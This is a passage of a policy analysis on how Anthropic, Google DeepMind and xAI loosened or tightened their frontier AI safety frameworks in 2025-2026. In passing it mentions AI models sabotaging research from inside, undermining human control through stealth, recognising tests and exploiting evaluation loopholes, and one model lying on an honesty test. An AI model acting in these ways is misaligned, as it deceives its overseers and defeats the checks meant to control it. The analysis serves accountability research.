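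He also pointed out that narrowing the standard gives security-minded employees weaker grounds for complaint. They can judge Anthropic's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers theft by these employees, being able to steal the weights easily is no longer evidence that Anthropic is breaking its policy.

His most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been violating its own policy before 14 May. The policy requires ASL-3 security, or equally strong interim measures, as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if the model is unreleased. If Anthropic's controls met only the narrower standard, it may already have been violating the policy when it changed the requirement.

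Greenblatt had no direct evidence of this, and he listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. It might have found a gap in a late security assessment and used stopgaps until it changed the policy. Or it might have made the formal ASL-3 decision after 14 May, although he thought that delaying the evaluation until the requirement was weaker would be especially bad.

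In the first two cases, Anthropic could have kept Opus 4 under interim measures, such as storing the weights in an isolated network, instead of amending the footnote, and applied the narrower standard from the next model onwards. That might have slowed its researchers considerably, but the change would have passed the timing test.

One reader defended late changes in general, arguing that when nobody understands a risk far in advance, a developer learns more as the decisive moment approaches, and even an unbiased developer will sometimes conclude that a lower bar is enough. Greenblatt agreed that a reasonable company might do this occasionally. But he thought that much of a published policy's value comes from letting outsiders criticise it before it applies, so a late weakening should count against a company unless the company explains it satisfactorily. The reader was sympathetic to this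 view and suggested a fixed period for public comment. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy before it takes effect, but doesn't set a minimum notice period.

Greenblatt did not think that weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic still describes version 2.2 as "a minor revision" in its version history (last updated in May 2026 in the copy consulted here), which refers readers to the changelog. Neither document includes the date of the decision or the reason it came in May.

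In the changelog, Anthropic does give reasons for the change itself, one for each kind of threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argues that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model therefore add little to the risk.

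Greenblatt had some sympathy with this, but he pointed out that people may steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that the stolen model could then spread widely. Anthropic describes stolen weights as giving attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that is central to its weapons scenarios. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit how many people can use the model afterwards.

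Anthropic's reason for narrowing the requirement at the automated AI research threshold is weaker. The company says that the threats there generally come from AI systems sabotaging its work from inside and do not depend on theft. If so, it is hard to see why it still requires ASL-3 security at this threshold, since that standard is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic needs to explain why it would guard against theft by criminals but not by an employee.

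Greenblatt thought theft mattered a great deal here, because a careless or hostile rival could use the stolen model to speed up its own research. ASL-3 security must also suffice for every model up to the next research threshold, which Anthropic sets at two years of AI progress in one year. Anthropic estimates this as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute in a year, compared with about 35-fold normally. A model well below that threshold could still be very valuable to a thief.

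Both reasons also applied before May. Anthropic had set the weapons threshold in October 2024 and separated the two research thresholds in March 2025, and its changelog cites no new study or incident. The difference in May was that Anthropic would soon have to show that it met the standard.

### Precaution and obligation

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the weapons risk. It never found that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and it said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

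This counts in the company's favour. A developer that wanted leniency could have declared the model safe, and outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. Anthropic instead acted on uncertain evidence, accepting the cost of running extra filters and the fact that they would wrongly block some legitimate requests. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to cross an equivalent threshold but had much weaker protections.

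Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for its next most advanced model, so it would have faced the same security standard whether or not Opus 4 crossed the threshold. The biology results therefore probably did not prompt the amendment. A more useful question is whether Anthropic would have changed the footnote if its security had already met the old version.

There is little public evidence on that. Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls and says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its initial design. At release, 5.2% of its employees worked on security and related roles, just within the 5–10% that the policy anticipated. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". None of this shows that the company's protections against insiders fell short, but it had ample means of assessing them before it amended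 the standard.

The word "precautionary" can also mislead. Anthropic chose ASL-3 voluntarily after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but ASL-3 security became compulsory once the company concluded that it could not rule out the risk from Opus 4. The lack of a definite finding therefore does not make the exemption harmless.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely's charge concerned a different commitment. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, he quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". He wrote that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model even though its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

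A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, and pointed to the descriptions of major changes in past versions. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article with that reply and clarified that a redline linked from the version history discusses the change. But he maintained that the original promise had been more specific, because it also committed Anthropic to defining, before training an ASL-3 model, the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model approaching ASL-4.

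The charge holds for some parts of the promise and fails for others.

| Part of the promise | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Version 2.1 had set one for helping state weapons programmes and one for dramatically faster AI progress | No |
| Warning sign evaluations | The policy contained none, though Anthropic ran some ASL-4 tests on Opus 4 | Largely |
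| Safeguards | For weapons, Anthropic left them to "a future update"; for AI research, it required at least security against theft by states | Yes, if "define ASL-4" included safeguards |

Even the thresholds may have come too late for the original schedule. Anthropic published both on 31 March and says the training data for Opus 4 included web pages from as late as March, so the company may have set them after training began but before it finished.

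Anthropic's claim that the October 2024 revision superseded the promise is harder to assess. Zhu's comparison of the texts supports it, since the commitment is already missing from version 2.0. But Anthropic did not mention the removal in the changelog for that revision, only in the entry for March 2025, where it says it has "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. That wording implies that the promise was still in force until then. The company explained that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

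So Anthropic did disclose the change more than seven weeks before the release, as a reader of Lovely's article pointed out. The disclosure was easy to miss. In the March entry of its version history, Anthropic mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the old promise it replaced.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether the precautionary approach meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its promise. If Opus 4 never officially reached ASL-3, the deadline had not arrived. That defence fits the wording of the 2023 promise but defeats its purpose. Anthropic has to rule out ASL-4 for any model it treats as ASL-3, so it needs the next level's tests whether or not it has made a formal finding. If the deadline depended on that finding, the company could postpone it indefinitely by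 leaving each model's status undecided.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt pointed out the security amendment, and someone replied that it was "a more significant walkback". That seems right, because Anthropic had partly replaced the ASL-4 promise with published thresholds, while the amendment removed a protection from the standard it was about to apply.

### The scoring sheet for versions 2.1 and 2.2

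| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with access to weight systems leave the ASL-3 security standard (2.2) | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| ASL-4 evaluations no longer promised in advance (2.1) | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |

The insider exemption passes the disclosure test because Anthropic published a redline of the edit and a changelog entry listing who was out of scope before and after it. "Quietly" is fair in that Anthropic did not publicize the change, but anyone who checked the page could see that the requirement had been loosened. The changelog entry does not repeat the definition of a sophisticated insider, so someone who read only the entry might think the exemption covered just a few expert spies.

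The redline published on 14 May shows exactly what Anthropic changed, but not whether it made the change because the old requirement was about to apply to Opus 4. Outsiders had eight days to respond before Opus 4 was released, and they did not yet know that an ASL-3 release was coming.

The ASL-4 change fails on timing for the same reason as the other October 2024 changes, whether one dates it to October or March.

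Both approval marks are partial because the procedure for changing the policy had not changed and still gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust no veto. When Lovely suggested that Anthropic could walk back its commitments without public scrutiny, the spokesperson cited this procedure. Lovely replied in the article that the Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but the company's website listed only four directors. This is a reason not to assume that the board was independent of management, although it is unclear from the listing how many of the four the Trust had chosen.

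The insider exemption is more likely to be goalpost shifting than anything in the October 2024 revision. Anthropic loosened a safeguard just before it first had to rely on it, and its reasons were not new and only partly hold up. The change could still be recalibration, especially if few employees have access and the old wording required more than anyone had intended. Anthropic could do much to settle the question by publishing its last assessment against the old standard and the number of employees the exemption covers.

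## Google DeepMind and xAI, 2025–2026: vaguer wording and few explanations

Google DeepMind and xAI also rewrote their frameworks in 2025, and neither published a marked-up comparison with the earlier text. DeepMind announced version 3.0 in a September blog post that described the new thresholds as sharper. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Both companies replaced some specific wording with vaguer wording, so any judgment of their revisions depends partly on whether a vaguer threshold is also a looser one.

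### DeepMind's version 3.0

DeepMind calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025 and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* on 22 September 2025. The table shows the main changes identified by Stelling and colleagues and by Zhu.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, lower threshold | A model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | A model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "from historical rates" |
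| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One threshold: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The definitions mention "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Help to actors with low to medium resources "in reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale |
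| Who reviews the safeguards | One or more of three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| The written argument that a released model is safe | DeepMind "will" update it | DeepMind "may" update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Other developers' models | No provision | Can count when DeepMind judges its safeguards |

The missing "2x" probably matters less than the other two edits to the research threshold, because "e.g." made it an example and not a limit. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could speed up research that much, even if nobody had yet used it to do so, but version 3.0 requires the speedup to have happened.

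DeepMind also gave up its fixed baseline, so "historical rates" could refer to different periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI advanced by one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, by 1.5 units a year in 2025 and 2026, and by 2.2 units in 2027. Progress in 2027 would be more than twice the 2020–2024 rate, but only 47% faster than in the previous two years.

The provision on other developers' models applies when DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough for release. DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already public with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It attached no conditions to this provision, whereas OpenAI had attached four to a comparable clause in April, including a public acknowledgement. Still, the provision is one of five factors that DeepMind lists, and it doesn't appear among the factors for releasing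 models that speed up AI research. The misuse thresholds themselves use a world without generative AI as their baseline, so rivals' models cannot raise them.

DeepMind is more permissive about security. It recommends a level of protection for the model weights at each threshold, but it can accept less if its security matches that of similar models. This exception also applies to the research thresholds.

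### The claim that the thresholds were "sharpened"

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version of DeepMind's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that most need rigorous governance. They also said that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and that the revision drew on lessons from using earlier versions.

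If "sharpened" means "made more exact", as most readers would assume, the claim is wrong for the thresholds in the table. More charitably, DeepMind may have meant that it had narrowed them to the worst harms, which would fit the phrase "at severe scale". But that would make some thresholds harder to reach, which the announcement does not make clear. It also gives no specific reason for dropping the numerical examples, the fixed baseline or the names of the councils.

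DeepMind explained its additions better. It introduced a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that DeepMind developed new tests for this ability, some with human participants. DeepMind also extended its pre-release reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach a research threshold. Such use can be risky even if no customer ever gets access to them.

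Zhu's count shows the same imbalance. Of the 32 material changes in version 3.0, 17 loosened or removed a commitment, seven tightened one and eight added one. DeepMind clearly announced three of the tightenings and five of the additions, but none of the 17 loosenings. The framework's "Past Updates and Changes" section lists only the dates of the two earlier versions. In March 2025, by contrast, DeepMind added a page to version 2.0 just to record a corrected link.

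DeepMind named no Gemini model in the framework or the announcement, so readers can't tell from them whether one was close to an old threshold. Greenblatt had judged in May that Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross an equivalent threshold. If he was right, the new weapons wording could have affected DeepMind almost immediately, because the company wrote the "reference scenarios" that now define the threshold and left them out of the framework.

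### Version 3.1 as a counter-example

Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Zhu found that it materially changed 16 existing commitments, strengthening ten and weakening six. DeepMind also added 11 new commitments.

The main addition was a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones. One covers models that could help cause weapons attacks with "significant but not severe harm". This suggests that version 3.0's focus on severe harm had left a gap.

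Another threshold covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that DeepMind can't rule out their undermining human control. Version 3.0 had a nearly identical threshold, but only as an illustration, for which monitoring "may be applied". DeepMind now promises periodic risk assessments once a model reaches this level, and further safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. It dropped a second illustrative level, which covered models whose reasoning can escape that monitoring and for which it had listed only future research.

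DeepMind also raised its recommended security for the misuse thresholds from Level 2 to a new Level 2+, which addresses insiders and well-resourced criminals or other attackers outside government. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on insiders a year earlier. Level 2+ measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. But the new level is still a recommendation, and DeepMind kept the option of matching the security of similar models instead.

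Other edits gave the company more room:

- DeepMind promises to review the framework every year, where it had promised to update it.
- Internal deployments now need a prior safety review if they are "high-risk", not if they are "large scale". This could cover more of them or fewer, depending on how DeepMind judges the risk.
- DeepMind can wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), it had described preparing such plans in advance as a core part of any framework.
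- If a model sets off an early warning but DeepMind judges it still far from the critical level, the company can change the warning mark.

The last of these closely resembles what the invented developer did when it raised its exam mark after seeing the score. The change may well be sensible, since a warning that goes off for harmless models is badly set. But DeepMind doesn't list the marks in its framework, so a reader couldn't tell from it if one changed.

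Another edit changes when DeepMind must reassess an updated model. Version 3.0 required reassessment after a "material increase in performance". DeepMind's stated reason was that such an increase might undermine its grounds for considering the model's risks acceptable. Version 3.1 makes this reason a second condition, so DeepMind must reassess the model only if it also believes the increase could undermine those grounds.

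The Midas Project had challenged Google over this rule after the Deep Think update two months earlier. Google had replied that existing evaluations covered the model, and the new condition would make that reply easier to defend. DeepMind may just have been writing down how it had always read the rule, and it also described routine checks for detecting large improvements. Even so, it loosened the rule shortly after critics had accused the company of breaking it.

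DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten tightenings in version 3.1 and none of the six loosenings. It therefore gave a one-sided picture of a revision that mostly strengthened the framework. If vague mentions count as silent, the silent revision rate fell from 75% for version 3.0 to 48% for version 3.1, the lowest of the eight revisions Zhu could compare this way. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, rates the revision as an improvement overall but notes that DeepMind issued no press release and calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph, in which DeepMind describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined" without naming anyone who holds them.

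### xAI's four unexplained revisions

Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, the first two of which replaced drafts. No other developer in the study left a revision completely unexplained.

| Revision | Material changes | Loosened or removed | Tightened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 February to 20 August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
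| 20 August to 30 December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 December 2025 to 30 June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu calculates the silent revision rate only when a developer has published an account of its changes, so xAI has no rate, even though its readers had to find all 88 changes themselves. Two days after publishing its August framework, xAI also replaced the file without updating its date. The new copy no longer listed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, among the organisations that had helped choose topics for xAI's biological weapons filter. Zhu judged that edit immaterial.

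The most important loss in August 2025 was xAI's February commitment to have its safeguards tested by external red teams, specialists who try to defeat a system's protections. In August, xAI wrote only that it "may also provide" unredacted versions of its publications to "vetted and qualified" external red teams or to government agencies. Access to these documents would not, by itself, let red teams test the safeguards.

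Stelling and colleagues treat this sentence as what remains of the testing promise. Zhu matches the promise to a different sentence and codes it as weakened because the parties involved changed. On either reading, xAI no longer committed to testing by outsiders.

xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. In February it had committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and in August it wrote "we may notify". These edits lowered its marks from Stelling and colleagues for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

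In xAI's defence, both February documents were drafts, and a company should be free to change a draft before adopting it. But publishing a draft invites outsiders to comment, and they can't tell whether xAI considered outside testing impractical, too expensive or unnecessary. The defence doesn't apply to the June 2026 revision, which replaced a final text and was the largest of the four.

In that revision, xAI removed its 50% limit on lying in the MASK honesty test, which it had planned to supplement with limits based on other tests. Under the new text, xAI applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk", with a security margin, and judges whether the result is acceptable.

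xAI had already run into trouble with the old limit when the coding model scored 71.9%, and a later model barely passed at 49%. xAI may have rewritten the criterion for an unrelated reason, such as adapting its text to regulators, since "systemic risk" is a term from European AI law. But it has not said so, and it could have kept the number alongside the new wording.

### Is a vaguer threshold a looser one?

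A vague threshold can be read as any of a range of limits. Suppose "substantially accelerating" could reasonably mean anything from 1.5 to three times the earlier rate. A cautious developer could act at 1.5 times, sooner than a limit of two would require. But outsiders couldn't show that a less cautious developer had ignored its threshold until progress had tripled. The vague threshold therefore constrains a developer only as much as its loosest defensible reading does. This supports Zhu's decision to count the loss of a number as a weakening, although it doesn't show that a developer that drops the number will be less careful.

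There is a serious case for the vaguer wording, because nobody has an agreed unit of AI progress. Two competent teams could measure the same year's progress and get 1.5 and 3. A threshold of 2 would then look exact, but whoever chose the measure would effectively decide whether it had been crossed. Critics of the Frontier Safety Framework can fairly ask for a number, but DeepMind could not have supplied a very meaningful one.

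xAI's limit on dishonesty shows other ways in which a number can mislead. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a score of 49% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, too wide to tell whether the model was really below 50%. A developer may also train a model until it just passes, or argue that the test doesn't apply. Models can distort the results as well. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good score on an honesty test might then mean only that the model had recognised the test.

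These are good reasons not to let a number settle the decision, but weaker reasons not to publish one. DeepMind still sets numerical warning marks for its evaluations. It could publish them as indicators, explain their limits and list each change to them. Outsiders would then see when a model had passed a mark and could ask why DeepMind still considered it safe. DeepMind would have good reason to withhold a mark only for biology or cybersecurity tests whose details could help an attacker.

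Some vague thresholds are still strict. DeepMind's new level for stealth contains no number, but a model reaches it as soon as the company "cannot rule out" that the model could undermine human control. The revised research threshold requires that a model has already sped up progress, so a model whose effect is uncertain stays below it. Readers should therefore check how a threshold treats unclear evidence, as well as whether it contains a number.

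### The scoring sheets

The first sheet covers DeepMind.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold loses its benchmark and fixed baseline (3.0) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Partial |
| Other developers' models can count in release decisions (3.0) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Partial | Fail |
| Named councils become an "appropriate governance function" (3.0) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Fail |
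| Better performance alone no longer requires reassessment (3.1) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
| Tracked Capability Levels added (3.1) | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Partial | Pass |

The timing marks follow the rule used for Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepMind had experience applying its earlier versions, and it did not exempt any existing model from the new ones. It says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each update, but it does not say which bodies these are or whether they can reject an update. DeepMind gets partial marks for reasons because it makes arguments in the framework itself, but those arguments applied equally to the previous version.

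The second sheet covers xAI.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red-team testing of safeguards dropped (August 2025) | Unknown | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Fail |
| "Immediately" notifying law enforcement becomes "may" (August 2025) | Unknown | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Fail |
| Limit on dishonesty replaced by a general criterion (June 2026) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Fail |

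xAI's marks are worse, mostly because it explained nothing. That makes its revisions harder to defend, but it isn't direct evidence of motive. The dishonesty limit is different, because one of xAI's released models had already scored well above it. Of all the changes on the two sheets, this one is the most likely to be goalpost shifting. DeepMind's new condition for reassessment comes next, since it too eased a rule that the company had recently had to defend. The evidence on DeepMind's research threshold is weaker, because the new wording would make a later breach harder to prove but nothing in the announcement or the framework indicates that the old wording was about to delay a model.

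## Anthropic, February 2026: the commitment to pause withdrawn

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company dropped its promise that, whatever other developers did, it would hold back a dangerous model until the safeguards were ready. It kept the safeguards it already had. Anthropic and the employee who led the rewrite both defended the change openly and at length, so it is a good case for asking how far publishing the reasons for a change can excuse it.

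### What the earlier policy required

In version 2.2, the instructions for a shortfall in safeguards covered only ASL-3. They included Anthropic's promise to pause training until ASL-3 security was in place. By February 2026 those safeguards had been running for nine months, so the promise had little remaining effect.

For more dangerous models, the duty to stop followed from other passages. Anthropic could deploy a model under ASL-3 only after confirming that it was far enough below the next thresholds. A model that could substantially help a state weapons programme would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, and the policy did not permit its release without them. Anthropic also promised to write and rehearse procedures for "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds".

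Outsiders took this as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summed up the policy as meaning that Anthropic "would stop building" its tools if it believed they had outstripped its ability to control them.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which later became broader. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, trace it to the 2023 text, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle.

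### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the recommendations in the industry column are to provide a "strong argument" that a given harm will not happen.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
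|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Argue the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
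| Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Argue that the model will not do this |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, and publish findings for outside review | Argue that neither top-tier states, nor malicious insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

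Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the second and fourth rows, its plan falls well short of what it says safety requires. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to carry out its plan.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost commitment. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious yet achievable" and grades itself on. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company says it will strive not to weaken one merely because it can't reach it. Some early goals were modest. By 2 April, five weeks after the revision, Anthropic had completed two of them by launching a set of ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the goal of launching the security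 projects with more detailed goals for the projects.

The other is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all public models, and internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must say how dangerous it thinks its models are in absolute terms and why the benefits justify the risk. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models have already made the world dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The Trust can therefore refuse approval, which it cannot do for changes to the policy.

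Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic said it was already running pilot reviews, though no model required one yet.

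### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
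| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose four other developers reach this level at about the same time as Anthropic, and three can show that their models are safe. Anthropic has no clear lead, and the fourth developer is careless, so neither commitment to delay applies. This is close to the situation Anthropic says it wrote version 3.0 to prepare for.

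Version 3.0 also reversed the default when evidence is lacking. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it acknowledges it will often lack.

Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still delay even when it is not required to. It kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4.

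### The reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave

Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer pauses while competitors carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). In the policy, Anthropic says that this situation had not yet arisen.

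A second reason is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the rewrite and says he had pushed for it for about a year. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that a pause in this zone would look alarmist and would mainly help rivals raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a pause. He said he had a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but had little confidence that anyone could reliably specify them in advance.

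Karnofsky argues that the old requirements had begun to distort Anthropic's safety work. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds, and the company's leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work about as severely. Staff could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline moved.

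He felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one of these lines, because declaring that one had could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But he was an insider describing the pressure that a threshold is likely to create when declaring it crossed would harm the company.

He thought the old targets had also skewed the security work towards protecting the model weights over duller improvements that guard against many threats. Staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security covered sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. If so, the May 2025 footnote may have settled a real disagreement, though in the way that was easier for Anthropic.

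These arguments are specific, but some support the change better than others. Anthropic says the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company, and cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which calls its security level 5 "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the ASL-4 standard that Anthropic stopped committing to corresponds to RAND's level 4. Level 4 may also be out of reach, and version 2.2 allowed that the highest research threshold might need more than ASL-4. The quotation doesn't establish that level 4 is out of reach, however, and readers must rely mostly on Karnofsky's judgement.

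Anthropic reduced the pressure said to distort its assessments by attaching milder consequences to a finding of danger. It could instead have let people who would not bear those consequences make the finding. Karnofsky replied that few suitable reviewers exist, and that the company would have little recourse if one judged it unreasonably on the basis of confidential evidence. He conceded that the trigger for compulsory review should ideally have been lower, and that it was set where it was partly for lack of time.

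### Always open to revision, but widely thought binding

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not match them. He was frustrated that people treated the first version as sacred, and said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected this.

He is right about the text, but a general right to revise doesn't show that a particular revision is justified. Every developer has that right, so if having it were enough to answer this complaint, it would be enough to answer all of them. The exception in the footnote was narrower and came with conditions. Anthropic did not invoke it and instead removed the commitment in advance.

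Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until the exception applied. He thought two incompatible plans would confuse staff, and that a change at the last moment would teach other developers to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. That is a reasonable defence of acting early, but because Anthropic did so, it never had to show that the conditions of its exception were met.

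Karnofsky admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic benefited from it, because staff build safeguards faster if they believe a launch will wait for them. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from public goals and the embarrassment of missing them, and he expects the roadmap to preserve it. He compares pursuing the old targets to chasing a world record, which he says makes a runner slower than chasing a personal best. But he says it is an open question whether goals will work as well without the threat of delay.

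### GovAI's analysis and other critics

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind when it had to pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the open withdrawal, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

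They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators. A Risk Report that found the danger too high but justified the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the loosening without adopting the new reports.

Their three choices leave out a middle course. Anthropic could have given up the safeguards it thought impossible and still attached firm consequences to those it could achieve. Their own suggestions point towards this, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. They also observed that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation than it has.

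Chris Painter of METR warned of gradual slippage. A fixed threshold requires a decision at an identifiable moment. If a company instead weighs risks and benefits in one report after another, each model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and nobody ever has to decide whether the total risk has become too high. Regular publication helps because outsiders can compare a new report with much older ones, but it doesn't establish when to stop.

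### How close the thresholds were

On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Crossing it would not in itself have required a pause. Version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with one.

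The thresholds that required ASL-4 were further away. Karnofsky did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and there is no public evidence that the pause commitment was about to delay Opus 4.6. But Anthropic expected the commitment to matter within about two years.

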